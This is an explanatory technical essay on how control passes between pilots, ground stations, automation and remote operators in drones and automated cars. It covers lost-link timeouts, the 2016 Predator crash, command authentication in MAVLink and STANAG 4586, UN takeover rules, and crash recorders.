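ICAO sets no single decision time for declaring a lost link. It reasons that a drone can't declare one at every interruption, and that the longest acceptable wait depends on the aircraft's design and the circumstances of the flight. ATSB's *Collision with terrain involving Lockheed Martin Stalker XE VTOL UAS* describes a drone that began its lost-link response two seconds after an interruption in 2016. The drone maker Skydio lets the operator choose the timeout.

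A short timeout causes needless fallbacks, each of which can send an aircraft off its route and make controllers move others, but a long timeout leaves the aircraft unattended for longer when the link has failed.

Take a drone flying at 50 metres per second whose link drops out ten times an hour, for two seconds on average. Suppose that short dropouts are common and long ones increasingly rare, in an exponential pattern. With *n* dropouts an hour of average length *m*, a timeout of *T* gives:

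needless fallbacks per hour = *n* × e^(−*T* ÷ *m*)

| Timeout | One needless fallback every | Distance flown before the fallback starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 16 minutes | 100 m |
| 5 s | 73 minutes | 250 m |
| 10 s | 15 hours | 500 m |
| 15 s | 180 hours | 750 m |
| 30 s | More than 300,000 hours | 1,500 m |

The table alone favours a long timeout, but the drone also has to respond before it reaches a hazard:

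longest timeout = time to the nearest hazard − time the fallback needs to avoid it

If the nearest hazard could be 1,500 metres ahead, the drone could reach it in 30 seconds. If the fallback needs 12 seconds to turn the drone clear, the timeout can't exceed 18 seconds. A 15-second timeout leaves a margin of three seconds. If the hazard were only 20 seconds away, the limit would be eight seconds, and the operator would have to accept a needless fallback every few hours or find a better link.

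Real dropouts may not follow this pattern. A hill can block a signal for several minutes, so an operator should use measurements from the planned route instead of an average from elsewhere.

The timer should also be reset only after the link has worked properly for a while. Suppose the link fails for a minute, but one stray message gets through every eight seconds. If each message resets a ten-second timer, the drone never enters the lost state, even though nobody can fly it.

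A car with nobody steering can drift out of its lane in about a second, so its fallback has to start steering at once, without a timeout. The fallback can still wait a few seconds before braking to a stop, because stopping causes trouble if the alarm was false.

### When the link comes back

If the link recovers by itself during the decision time, the pilot carries on. After a lost link, Sierra Leone's rules require "a remote pilot action" before the system returns to normal.

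ICAO's only stated reason for the rule is that drones should behave in a standard way, but the rule also prevents a returning radio signal from silently putting whoever held control before back in control. A console may transmit its throttle and heading settings even when nobody is paying attention to them. By the time the link returns, the pilot may have moved those controls, left the seat or agreed that another station should take over. If the aircraft acts on the first command it receives, the fallback ends without anyone having decided that it should.

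Grant numbers can enforce the rule. If the pilot held grant 42 when the link failed, the arbiter issues grant 43 to the fallback. The pilot's commands, still marked 42, then fail even over a perfect link, until the pilot asks for control and receives grant 44.

The US Air Force lost a Predator on 8 March 2016 because nobody noticed that a link had come back. The aircraft was on a combat support mission in the Middle East region, and its crew was at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017), the pilot was updating the emergency route at about 14:54 UTC when a software fault froze his console. The link failed at the same time.

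The first step on the lost-link checklist was to disable the command signal. This would have kept the aircraft on its emergency route, but the crew couldn't do it from the frozen console. At about 15:06 they switched to the second console instead. For five to seven seconds the link worked in both directions, and the display showed the Predator flying south on its emergency route.

Then the link dropped again. Staff at the satellite station had muted the command signal, and an instructor with the crew asked them to restore it. The signal to the aircraft returned, but the signal from the aircraft did not, so the crew's screens did not show that the console was in command. The crew thought the Predator was still on its way home.

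In fact the aircraft had turned back to the northwest, the heading set before the failure. The second console's throttle lever doubled as the camera's zoom control and was all the way back, which set the engine to idle. The automation was still holding the set airspeed, and with so little power it could do that only by descending. The aircraft dropped below radar coverage at 15:14 and probably hit the ground at about 15:21. Nobody was hurt.

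The problem with the lever was the same as at Nogales ten years earlier. Unlike the Nogales crew, this crew completed their checklist, but it didn't include matching the throttles.

The crew were also unsure which of them was in charge. The pilot had 74 hours on the Predator and thought that responsibility had passed to the instructor, who had joined them unannounced. The instructor thought the pilot was in complete control of the emergency. The investigators listed the instructor's presence and the unclear checklists as contributing factors. They said the main cause was the lack of any clear sign that the command signal was still getting through, combined with the idle throttle and the airspeed hold.

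A rule like ICAO's would probably have kept the Predator on its emergency route, but only if the designers had chosen the right action to count as accepting control. If they had chosen switching consoles or asking the satellite station to restore the signal, the idle throttle setting would still have taken effect. The pilot should have to accept control after the link returns, while the screen shows the aircraft's position and the console's settings.

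The aircraft can also check that the link works in both directions by numbering its status reports and having the station attach the latest number it has received to each command. If that number stops rising, the station is sending commands without receiving new reports of their effect, and the arbiter can refuse to renew the station's lease.

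## How does a machine know that a command comes from the party in control?

A drone's radio receives whatever anyone in range transmits on its frequency, including messages that falsely name station B as the sender and carry B's grant number, 42. The arbiter's record of who is in control protects the drone only if the arbiter can distinguish B's commands from everyone else's.

### Four checks

Before carrying out a command, the arbiter must check who sent it, whether anyone altered it on the way, whether it is fresh, and whether the sender is the current holder. *Authentication* proves who sent the command, and *authorisation* is the separate check that this sender may give it now.

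| Check | What can get through without it |
|---|---|
| Who sent it | A stranger's command in the holder's name |
| Whether anyone altered it | "Climb 10 metres", changed to "climb 100 metres" |
| Whether it is fresh | A recording of yesterday's "land now" |
| Whether the sender is the holder | A command from a station that gave up control a minute ago |

A *message authentication code* takes care of the first two. Station B and the drone share a secret key, which is a long random number. B's software feeds the key and the message into a function that returns a short tag, and sends the tag along with the message:

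tag = f(key, message)

The arbiter repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and compares the result with the tag sent with the message. Any change to the message almost certainly changes the tag, and nobody can work out the right tag without the key. An ordinary checksum detects errors caused by radio noise, but it uses no key, so anyone who alters the message can recompute it.

Somebody who records a genuine "land now" command can transmit it again later without knowing the key, because the copy has the same valid tag. This is called a *replay*. To prevent it, B can number its messages, with the tag covering the number, and the arbiter can reject any message whose number isn't higher than the last one it accepted. The arbiter has to store that number through a restart, or old messages would work again.

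A timestamp lets the machine detect a delayed message, as long as the sender's and receiver's clocks roughly agree. A counter alone misses the delay if nothing newer has arrived, because the message's number is still unused, so a careful design uses both.

### Genuine, but wrong to obey

Suppose station A has just handed the drone over to station B, and A's pilot nudges the stick. The drone should ignore that command, even though it comes from a real station, nobody has altered it, and it is only a fifth of a second old.

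Grant numbers deal with this only if the tag covers them and the arbiter ties each one to a particular station's key. If the tag left out the grant number, somebody could take an old command and change its 41 to 42. If the arbiter accepted 42 from any station with a valid key, A could put 42 on its own commands, by mistake or on purpose. With B in control under grant 42, the arbiter should respond like this:

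| Command that arrives | Response |
|---|---|
| B's "turn right", marked 42, tagged with B's key | Carries it out |
| The same message a second time | Rejects it as a replay |
| A's "turn left", marked 41, tagged with A's key | Rejects it: genuine, but grant 41 has ended |
| A's "turn left", marked 42, tagged with A's key | Rejects it: grant 42 belongs to B |
| "Turn left" in B's name, marked 42, with the wrong tag | Rejects it as forged or altered |

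The arbiter's messages need tags too. A forged grant could make a second station act as holder, and a forged notice that B has taken over could make A give up control.

These four checks establish which station sent a command, but not whether the person there meant to send it. Commands from the McCain's lee helm would have passed all four.

### What MAVLink's signature covers

Many small drones and their ground stations communicate in a message format called MAVLink. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* specifies optional signing for the format's second version. The sender adds 13 bytes to each signed message: one for the number of the radio link, six for a timestamp and six for a signature. To compute the signature, the sender applies a standard hash function (SHA-256) to a 32-byte secret key, the whole message, the link number and the timestamp, then keeps the first 48 bits of the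 result.

A random guess at the tag has one chance in about 281 trillion of being right. At a thousand guesses a second, a correct one would take about 8,900 years on average. The signature doesn't hide the message, so anyone in range can still read it.

The drone rejects a message as stale if its timestamp is older than that of the last message from the same sender on the same link, or more than a minute behind the drone's clock. A station with a slow clock can catch up, because each device moves its clock forward when it receives a correctly signed message with a later timestamp.

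The one-minute allowance leaves a small gap. Suppose A uses both Wi-Fi and a slower radio, and a command is delayed on the radio link for 40 seconds. MAVLink tracks the two links separately, so it can still accept the late command as the newest on the radio link. If A has handed control to B and taken it back in the meantime, checking that A is in control won't catch the old command either. A grant number would show that the command came from A's earlier grant, but MAVLink commands don't carry one.

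Sharing a key among several stations creates a larger weakness. Every MAVLink message includes a number from 1 to 255 that identifies its sender, and the signature covers that number, so an outsider can't change it. But any station with the key can produce a valid signature under any number, so the signature proves only that the message came from somebody in the group. Even if the crew trust each other, the drone will treat two laptops as one station if they have the same number by mistake.

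Giving each station its own key would solve this, provided the drone also checks that the key matches the number. MAVLink's specification allows a device to store several keys, but its standard C and Python libraries support only one per link.

Changing the key is also a poor way to move control from one station to another. PX4, an open-source autopilot, rejects key changes while the drone is armed (ready to fly), according to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, so an operator can't shut out one station mid-flight by giving the others a new key. The key should identify the station, and the arbiter's record should determine whether that station is in control.

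Drones that support signing don't necessarily require it. MAVLink lets designers accept unsigned messages over a USB cable, for example, or until the first signed message arrives, or always. Ground-station software has been catching up. The program QGroundControl added signing with stored, named keys in March 2026, through DonLakeFlyer's *Add MAVLink 2 message signing support* (2026).

### How a MAVLink station asks for control

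A separate set of messages records who is in control. MAVLink's *Dialect*, the list of messages under development, still marks them as work in progress and unsuitable for production use. One component on the drone, usually the autopilot, acts as the arbiter. If A is in control and B wants to take over, the exchange goes as follows:

1. B sends the arbiter a request for control.
2. If A has allowed takeovers in advance, the arbiter grants the request at once.
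3. Otherwise the arbiter refuses and notifies A that B has asked.
4. A can release control, or allow takeovers for 10 seconds, during which B has to ask again.
5. The arbiter announces the new holder to everyone, and repeats the announcement about once a second.

A station can also give up control without a request. If a station that is not in control sends a command, the drone replies "not in control", but any station can still request data such as the drone's position. If all the stations in control disconnect, the drone starts its fallback and announces that no station is in control.

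A single setting determines whether a handoff requires both parties or only one, much as the choice of steering mode did on the McCain. The 10-second permission isn't specific to B, so a third station could request control before B does and get it.

In another mode, several stations can send most commands but only one can steer by hand. A station requests this mode by giving a range of station numbers, which can let in more stations than the crew intended. An operator who lists stations 200 and 254 also admits any station numbered 201 to 253. *Multi GCS update* (Davidsastresas, 2026) proposed that QGroundControl warn operators about this and stop a station from sending joystick commands while another is in control. Blocking those commands would prevent many accidents, but the drone still has to refuse them itself, because other programs may still send them.

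These messages do not prove who is asking. Davidsastresas (2025), one of the protocol's developers, explains that the protocol leaves out security and assumes that the operators are in contact and cooperating. Signing the messages can prove which station sent them if each station has its own key. If stations share a key, the check on who is in control depends on every station giving its own number rather than another's.

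An older MAVLink message combined the two jobs. According to MAVLink's common message set, a station requested control with a password of up to 25 characters, and the drone could refuse because the password was wrong or because somebody else was already in control. But a password given only at the start doesn't protect the commands that follow.

### Levels of control in the NATO standard

Military drones from different countries may need to work with each other's ground stations. The 2012 edition of NATO's *STANAG 4586* divides what a station may do into five levels:

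| Level | What the station can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive sensor data indirectly, through another system |
| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the aircraft |
| 3 | Control the *payload*, such as a camera |
| 4 | Fly the aircraft, except for launch and recovery |
| 5 | Launch and recover the aircraft |

The levels are independent, so a station can control the camera without controlling the aircraft, or the reverse. This fits the principle of one holder for each function better than a single record for the whole drone would.

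To get control, a station first sends an authorisation request, either to a particular aircraft or as a broadcast to find out what is available. A *vehicle specific module*, which may be on board or on the ground, replies. It translates between the standard messages and those of a particular aircraft. A module that can control several types of aircraft or payload answers a broadcast with a separate reply for each. Once the request and reply have established an authorised connection, the station may send the commands that belong to its level. It may not send commands for steering, the engine or ending the flight without such a connection.

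The standard also recommends that whoever flies the aircraft control at least one of its radio terminals. Otherwise a camera operator could change the settings of the link the pilot depends on.

The message format provides little proof of who sent a command. Each message has a four-byte sender number, which includes a country code, but a sender could enter a false one. The optional checksum is a plain sum of the bytes, the sequence number field is unused, and the timestamp is recommended but not required. For encryption, the standard refers to separate NATO work. The data link that carries the messages therefore has to protect against forgery, alteration and replay. If several stations share that link, it also has to identify which one sent each command, or it will have the same weakness as a shared MAVLink key.

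NATO has since revised the standard, so newer systems may use different messages. A catalogue lists the next edition's interface document, NATO's *Standard Interfaces of Unmanned Aircraft (UA) Control System (UCS)* (2017), as superseded in 2021. The U.S. Army has also built on the standard's messages and added what it describes as a more robust handover process.

### What ICAO requires

The international rules set a goal but do not specify how to meet it. In the version adopted by the Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority, the command link must enable the aircraft to "unambiguously and at any time ensure that it is controlled by an authorized" remote pilot station.

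This wording places the check with the aircraft, so a list of approved stations kept at an operations centre isn't enough. "At any time" also rules out checking a password only when a station connects. "Unambiguously" is harder to interpret. If two stations share a key and are both approved for the flight, the aircraft can verify that an authorised station is in control, but not which one. The wording may permit that, but such a check would not be enough to stop the station that previously held control from interfering.

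The rules also require operators to minimise the chance of anyone gaining unauthorised control of the remote pilot station, where even the best key would not stop an unauthorised person from sending commands.

The requirement makes no exception for emergencies. A station that gains control in a contingency has to be authenticated and authorised like any other.

### Can strict checks lock out a rescuer?

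Suppose the pilot at station B collapses, but the station keeps renewing its lease automatically. A trained pilot at station C could land the drone, but the arbiter rejects C's commands because B still holds the lease.

If C has its own valid key, the drone can already verify who is calling. Only the rule about the present holder blocks C, and the designer can relax that rule without weakening the others. The arbiter could let C override B as a listed rescue station, then issue C a new grant and sound an alarm at both stations.

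The developers of ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, were debating this in May 2026. In *development.xml*, the developer peterbarker lists several needs, including a way to make sure that someone always has access to the vehicle. One colleague suggested a simple "steal control" function that always works, and another wanted the main pilot always to be able to take over by hand-held radio. peterbarker also lists the need to prevent users from taking control of a vehicle by accident, a particular concern where many stations share one radio network.

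Davidsastresas has since added to QGroundControl's to-do list an optional setting that would take control automatically when someone moves a joystick far enough. As with an autopilot that disengages when the pilot pushes the controls, the designer would have to choose a threshold low enough to avoid delaying a rescue but high enough that someone who bumps the joystick doesn't take control of the aircraft by accident.

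A rescuer who has no valid key is harder to help. Designers have three main ways to prepare for this:

| Method | Who can use it | Where it works | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical override | Anyone who can reach the controls | Cars, ships and factory machines, but not a drone in flight | An accidental push, or the wrong person at the controls |
| Emergency credential | People chosen beforehand | Wherever a command link still works | Somebody steals it, or nobody can find it |
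| Open stop command | More people than may steer, perhaps everyone nearby | Machines that have a safe way to stop | Needless or malicious stops |

A physical override relies on physical access instead of a key. A driver doesn't need a password for the brake pedal. MAVLink's designers suggest something similar for a drone on the ground, such as a button that makes it accept unsigned messages if held at start-up. PX4 keeps its key on a memory card, and according to its documentation, removing the card turns signing off. That helps a technician who has lost the key, but nobody can reach the card while the drone is in the air.

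A rescuer can take over a drone in flight without bypassing its checks only by using a credential issued in advance. The operator could give a standby pilot a separate emergency key before takeoff. The drone must be able to check the key without contacting a server, because the network may have failed. The key should expire after the flight, and each rescuer should have a different one so that the records show who used it. Under Sierra Leone's rules, the aircraft and the controlling station must already record the messages that manage the link, and the operator must keep them for at least 30 days. Each extra key adds to the risk of theft, which is a reason to issue very few.

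More people can safely be allowed to stop a machine than to steer it. But stopping can itself be dangerous, so a stop command should start the fallback controller instead of cutting the power. STANAG 4586 is stricter about its command to end a flight, which only a station with an authorised connection may send. That makes sense if ending the flight could mean destroying the aircraft.

A stop command from an outsider can't carry the current grant number, because the outsider isn't the holder. If the command travels by radio, it still needs protection against replay, or someone could record it once and use it to halt the machine repeatedly. When the machine receives the stop command, the fallback needs its own grant, as it does after a lost link. Otherwise, the holder's next routine command would cancel the stop.

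## How does an automated car know that a person has taken over?

A driver has no secret key, so a car can't check her commands the way a drone checks a station's. It has to judge from her hands, feet and eyes whether she has taken over, and any of these signs can be misleading. A hand on the wheel may belong to someone who is asleep. A foot on the brake shows that she wants to slow down, but not that she is ready to steer.

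In many cars that can steer themselves, the question never arises in law, because the rules treat the person as the driver all along.

### Two kinds of system

*Driver assistance* steers and controls the speed while a person watches the road and remains the driver. *Automated driving* does all the driving within set limits, such as on a motorway in good weather, and the person may do something else until the car prompts her to take over. The two can feel the same to the person in the driver's seat. SAE International, an engineering association, classes driver assistance of this kind as level 2 and automated driving as levels 3 to 5.

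*UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) sets out the UN rules for driver assistance systems. According to its introduction, these systems never replace the driver, so "there is no transfer in the driver's responsibility for control of the vehicle". But the software does turn the wheel, so the task of steering can still pass from the software to the driver. A driver who disengages lane-keeping while avoiding a pothole has to start steering, even if her legal responsibility has not changed.

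The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car itself drives. The system may operate at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. This version has applied since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises four later supplements in *UN R157* (2022), and none appears to change how a driver takes over.

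### From the request to the stop

When the driver needs to take over, the automation issues a *takeover request*, which the UN calls a transition demand. If the reason is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. If the reason is unexpected, such as roadworks or heavy rain, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. In both cases it keeps driving while it waits for a response.

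| Time since the request began | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel, adds a sound or vibration, and suspends films and other entertainment on its screens |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning stronger and adds one the driver can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*: it switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop |
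| At standstill | Switches the automation off and stays put until a person drives away |

The automation then stays unavailable until the driver switches the car off and on again. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre at once instead of waiting ten seconds.

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. In a minimal-risk manoeuvre, it should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, and stopping at that rate takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. A request for the driver to take over before a motorway exit therefore has to begin at least 525 metres before the exit, and earlier if the car brakes more gently.

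An obstacle leaves far less time than the ten seconds allowed for less urgent problems. A car approved for 130 km/h must have sensors that reach at least 150 metres ahead, and it covers that distance in just over four seconds. That is too short for a takeover request to be useful, so the rules require the automation itself to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane.

The rules also call for the car to stop in the lowest-risk place it can reach, such as a hard shoulder. Any car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, though it normally has to wait three seconds before starting the lane change.

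The car also has to check that somebody could respond to a takeover request before it makes one. If the driver leaves her seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt, the car must ask her to take over. It must also look for signs that she is awake and available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two kinds of sign in the last 30 seconds, it warns her, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must ask her to take over.

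Suppose a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h just after the car last detects a sign that she is available to drive. If the manufacturer uses the longest intervals allowed and the car brakes as soon as it is permitted to, she sleeps through 30 seconds of monitoring, 15 of warning, 10 of takeover request and 9 of braking. The car stops after 64 seconds and a little over two kilometres. This delay is acceptable only because the automation can drive without her until the car stops.

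### What counts as an answer

Regulation 157 distinguishes between a driver who touches the controls and one who has taken over:

| What the driver does | How the car responds |
|---|---|
| Rests her hands on the wheel with no request in progress | Keeps driving |
| Steers with enough force for long enough | Switches the automation off |
| Brakes harder than the automation while holding the wheel | Switches the automation off |
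| Brakes harder than the automation with her hands off the wheel | Slows down as she asks, keeps steering, and starts a takeover request |
| Switches on the indicator | Starts a takeover request |
| Uses the off switch | Switches the automation off, provided she is in control of the steering |
| Takes the wheel after a request and looks at the road | Switches the automation off |
| Takes the wheel after a request but looks at her phone | Keeps driving, and keeps asking |

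The fourth row covers a startled driver who brakes hard before her hands reach the wheel. If braking alone switched the automation off, the car would slow down with nobody steering. Instead, she controls the speed while the automation keeps steering until she takes hold of the wheel.

In the last two rows, the car has to decide whether she is attentive. It counts her as attentive if she is looking mainly at the road ahead, is looking at the mirrors, or has her head turned mainly towards the driving task. A driver may pass this test without having understood the traffic around her.

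The regulation doesn't specify how hard a driver must steer to take over. It requires a "reasonable threshold" that combines force with duration and varies with the driver's attentiveness, and the manufacturer must justify its choice to the testers. Near Miami in 1972, 15 pounds of force could release an airliner's altitude hold whether or not the pilot was looking at his instruments. A car that takes the driver's gaze into account has another way to distinguish a deliberate pull from a knee against the wheel. But because each manufacturer chooses its own threshold, two approved cars may respond differently to the same pull, and a driver who changes cars has no way of knowing.

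A driver can therefore take over unilaterally at nearly any time, but the automation can hand over only if she takes part. However, the car may weaken or ignore a driver input that it predicts will cause an imminent collision, and it may delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed.

### How long do people take?

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined the average takeover times from 129 studies of cars at level 2 or above. They measured takeover time from the request, or from the start of the critical event, to the driver's first intervention. They compared conditions within studies and results between studies, and fitted a statistical model with several influences at once. The averages centred on about 2.7 seconds and ranged from 0.7 seconds to nearly 20.

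Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the takeover request included a sound or vibration. They took longer if they had been holding a device or looking away from the road. Conditions that raised the average response time also tended to increase the variation between drivers, so a slow average implies that some drivers were very slow.

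A safe time limit has to suit the slowest drivers, so an average of 2.7 seconds doesn't establish that a ten-second request is long enough. Many of these experiments also used emergencies, in which people hurry. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator with no emergency ahead, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Under Regulation 157, a car could have stopped before the slowest driver took over.

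In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after automated driving. Automation that switches off at the first valid sign of a takeover may therefore hand control to someone who cannot yet steer steadily. Regulation 157 partly allows for this by letting a corrective steering function stay on and fade gradually.

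A driver's own sense of being in control is also a poor guide, since it was associated with slower reactions in the 2026 Delft simulator study.

### Hands on the wheel, eyes on the road

Sensors can measure whether a driver is touching the wheel and where she is looking, but neither shows whether she understands that she needs to act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested this on a track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. Their volunteers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle. That vehicle then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not brake.

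Reminders had kept the drivers' hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, but 21 of 76 drivers still hit the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent this. Victor and colleagues concluded that the problem was cognitive, in that these drivers saw the object but didn't grasp that they had to act, since the car had handled everything else.

All 21 drivers might have passed the attention check in Regulation 157. The result isn't quite a fair test of the regulation, because nobody had asked these drivers to take over, and a loud request makes it much clearer that the car needs help. The result applies better to driver assistance, where the person is supposed to notice the problem without a request.

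The rules for driver assistance require the car to watch for physical signs of disengagement, warn the driver, and come to a safe stop if she doesn't respond. But according to the regulation, monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement".

Since then, regulators have relied more on monitoring. Amendments that became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025) allowed systems to start manoeuvres by themselves or skip reminders to hold the wheel (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2024). In January 2026 a UN working party backed a further series and sent it to a vote that June. It would allow such manoeuvres away from motorways, and also while the car is not asking for hands on the wheel. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), Norway thought this might bring assistance too close to automation. China asked what evidence showed that the earlier versions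 were safe enough. The chair of the group that drafted the amendments replied that each series adds new uses rather than correcting a safety defect in the last one.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objects that a driver can look ahead while thinking about something else. In ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), its specialist Frank Mütze adds that the driver remains fully responsible in law even as the car does more. The group has an interest in stricter rules, but the track experiment supports its point about gaze. A supporter of hands-free assistance could reply that the drivers in that experiment also had their hands on the wheel, so requiring hands would not have helped them. I find that reply convincing as a defence of hands-free driving, but it also suggests that neither checking a driver's gaze nor checking their hands is enough.

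### When only part of the system switches off

The clearest official evidence of mode confusion in cars is still the 111 crashes NHTSA identified in which Autosteer had switched off but cruise control had not. Regulation 157 forbids that combination after automated lane keeping. When the driver switches it off, the car may not automatically change to any other function that continuously steers or controls the speed. The car must also show that the automation has ended, and it must sound a warning unless the driver was answering a request to take over that had already made a sound. Emergency braking and similar protections stay on.

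The car then slows down, which can alert a driver who has misunderstood, though having to switch cruise control back on herself makes driving somewhat less comfortable.

Regulation 171 follows the same principle when a driver deliberately switches assistance off, but it is looser in other situations. A system may temporarily provide only speed control or only steering. Some features may be active while others stand by, and if one fails, the rest may keep working as long as the car shows the driver which ones remain. When the car reaches its limits and starts to cross a lane marking with no input from the driver, it must avoid a sudden loss of steering support and warn the driver.

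This would help a driver whose lane-keeping cuts out in a bend. It is less clear whether it would help the pothole driver, because she switched the steering assistance off herself. A useful test for any approved car would be to tug the wheel just hard enough to end the assistance, let go, and measure how far the car travels before a typical driver realises that nobody is steering.

Confusion can also arise when one car offers both assistance and automated driving. The driver may start a film thinking that the car is driving, when it is only assisting her. To prevent this, Regulation 157 requires a dedicated symbol, such as a steering wheel marked "AUTO", and a second indication that she can see while looking ahead. According to the rules for assistance, the better the system, the more likely drivers are to mistake it for full automation.

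### The new rules for automated driving

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum approved its first global rules for fully automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft, which will become Regulation 185, went out to member countries on 30 July 2026. It takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object (United Nations, 2026), so it can't come into force before the end of January 2027.

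The new rules cover much more than Regulation 157, but the older regulation may remain in force. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* lists a proposal under which Regulation 157 would no longer apply to lane-keeping systems already approved under the new rules.

Several governments already want to clarify how the new rules treat a handoff. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, together with the European Transport Safety Council, submitted a set of proposals, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. They concern gaps that a designer could fall into:

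| Uncertainty in the draft | Proposed answer |
|---|---|
| Does an early notice that the driver should get ready begin the handoff? | No, the handoff begins later |
| Must the car begin a handoff whenever the person asks for one? | Only if it judges that she is available to drive |
| Who is in control during the handoff? | The automation, until the handoff is complete |
| What if she isn't ready when the time runs out? | The car cancels the handoff and brings itself to a safer state, or carries on driving if she was the one who asked |
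| Is touching the wheel enough? | No, she must be in a position to use the controls and have responded appropriately, though her gaze may move between several relevant areas |

The last answer comes closest to testing the driver's ability. Steering correctly through a gentle curve is better evidence of that ability than only gripping the wheel. But this test takes time, and the car has to keep driving during it.

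The same group wants the automation to reduce its steering gradually as the person takes over, and to increase it again if the car starts to respond unsafely. Both would then steer for a few seconds, an arrangement that has supporters and critics. It would protect a driver who needs half a minute to steer steadily. But if the automation steers against her as she swerves around something it hasn't detected, the two are competing for control, so the car would have to show her clearly that it has increased its steering again.

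### A driver somewhere else

A remote operator can also control the car, instead of the automation or the person inside. In *remote assistance*, she gives the car information, for example that it may cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, but the automation keeps control and decides how to move. In *remote driving*, she takes control, steering and braking over a radio link.

The British government proposed this distinction to the UN in October 2026, along with two further categories: remote fleet managers, who only observe, and remote termination, which disables the automation until someone permits its use again. Definitions are needed because, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the draft regulation refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination.

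The line between advising and driving is easy to blur in practice. Suppose an operator draws a path on her screen and the car follows it. She is advising if the car still brakes for a pedestrian on that path and can refuse to follow it into a ditch, but she is driving if the car follows the path regardless, even if her employer calls it advising. If she is driving, an arbiter should record her as the holder of the steering and give her a grant number. An adviser doesn't need control of the steering, but she still needs authentication, because a forged "the road is clear" could be as dangerous as a forged steering command.

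Remote advice can also fail to arrive. When a power cut in December 2025 put out traffic lights in San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars sent more requests for confirmation than its staff could answer promptly, the company said afterwards. Nearly 1,600 cars stalled, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. The automation still had control of each car but was waiting for a person, and traffic built up behind it. The British paper raises a related question for the new rules about how a car should behave when the remote support it expects doesn't come.

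Tesla has reported a crash in which a remote operator was clearly driving. A Model Y had stopped on a dead-end street in Houston, and the operator took over, steered it onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph (about 3 km/h). In its report to NHTSA (13781-15395), Tesla entered the operator type as "Remote (Commercial / Test)". Walford notes that Tesla had not used this category before, although remote operators had also intervened in incidents in July 2025 and January 2026. Counting remote-driving crashes by that field alone would therefore give one, when there may have been three.

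The Houston filing doesn't establish why the operator hit the stump. Signal delay matters little at this speed, although it is a general concern in remote driving. If the picture takes 100 milliseconds to reach her and her command takes as long to return, the car moves 18 centimetres during the delay. At 50 km/h it would move 2.8 metres, before counting her own reaction time. A narrow view or a poor sense of the slope could do more harm than delay in a car park or a dead end.

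German law treats supervising a driverless car and driving a car remotely as separate jobs. Since 2021 it has allowed driverless cars with a "technical supervisor", who can approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes or switch the automation off, but doesn't steer. A separate ordinance, the *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung*, has permitted remote driving on public roads in approved areas since 1 December 2025, initially for a five-year trial.

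Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. A company therefore can't call a car autonomous while a remote operator is watching it, ready to intervene. In *Remote Driving* (2023), the Law Commission of England and Wales found that no law expressly prohibited remote driving, but that its legal position was uncertain. The commission advised the government to ban remote driving on public roads without special permission if the operator can't see the car directly and no safety driver is on board. It also advised against letting anyone drive a car in Britain from abroad, where the police could not easily reach them.

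A safety driver in the car can intervene, but also makes it less clear who is in control. In Bern on 19 May 2026, a remotely driven test vehicle of the Swiss company LOXO, with a safety driver behind the wheel, touched a parked vehicle while reversing into a space. The Machine Record's *A remotely driven LOXO test vehicle touched a parked vehicle* takes these facts from a Swiss government overview. A crash form that recorded only who was in the driver's seat would list the safety driver instead of the remote driver.

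### What a crash record can prove

Regulation 157 requires a recorder that logs each change of control. It records when the automation switched on or off, when and why it issued a takeover request, when it reduced or suppressed the driver's input, and when it began an emergency or minimal-risk manoeuvre. The automation can't start unless the recorder works, and investigators must be able to read the data after a serious crash, even if the car has lost power.

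An investigator can often tell from such a log whether the driver or the automation was in control. If the last entries are a takeover request and a minimal-risk manoeuvre, the automation was in control when the car stopped. If the log shows a steering override before the impact, the driver had taken over.

The intervals between events are harder to establish because the recorder's times have a resolution of one second. Two events logged one second apart may have been almost zero to almost two seconds apart. At 130 km/h, a car travels up to 72 metres in that range, which could determine whether the driver had any chance to avoid the crash. For events within the same second, the log must at least show their order.

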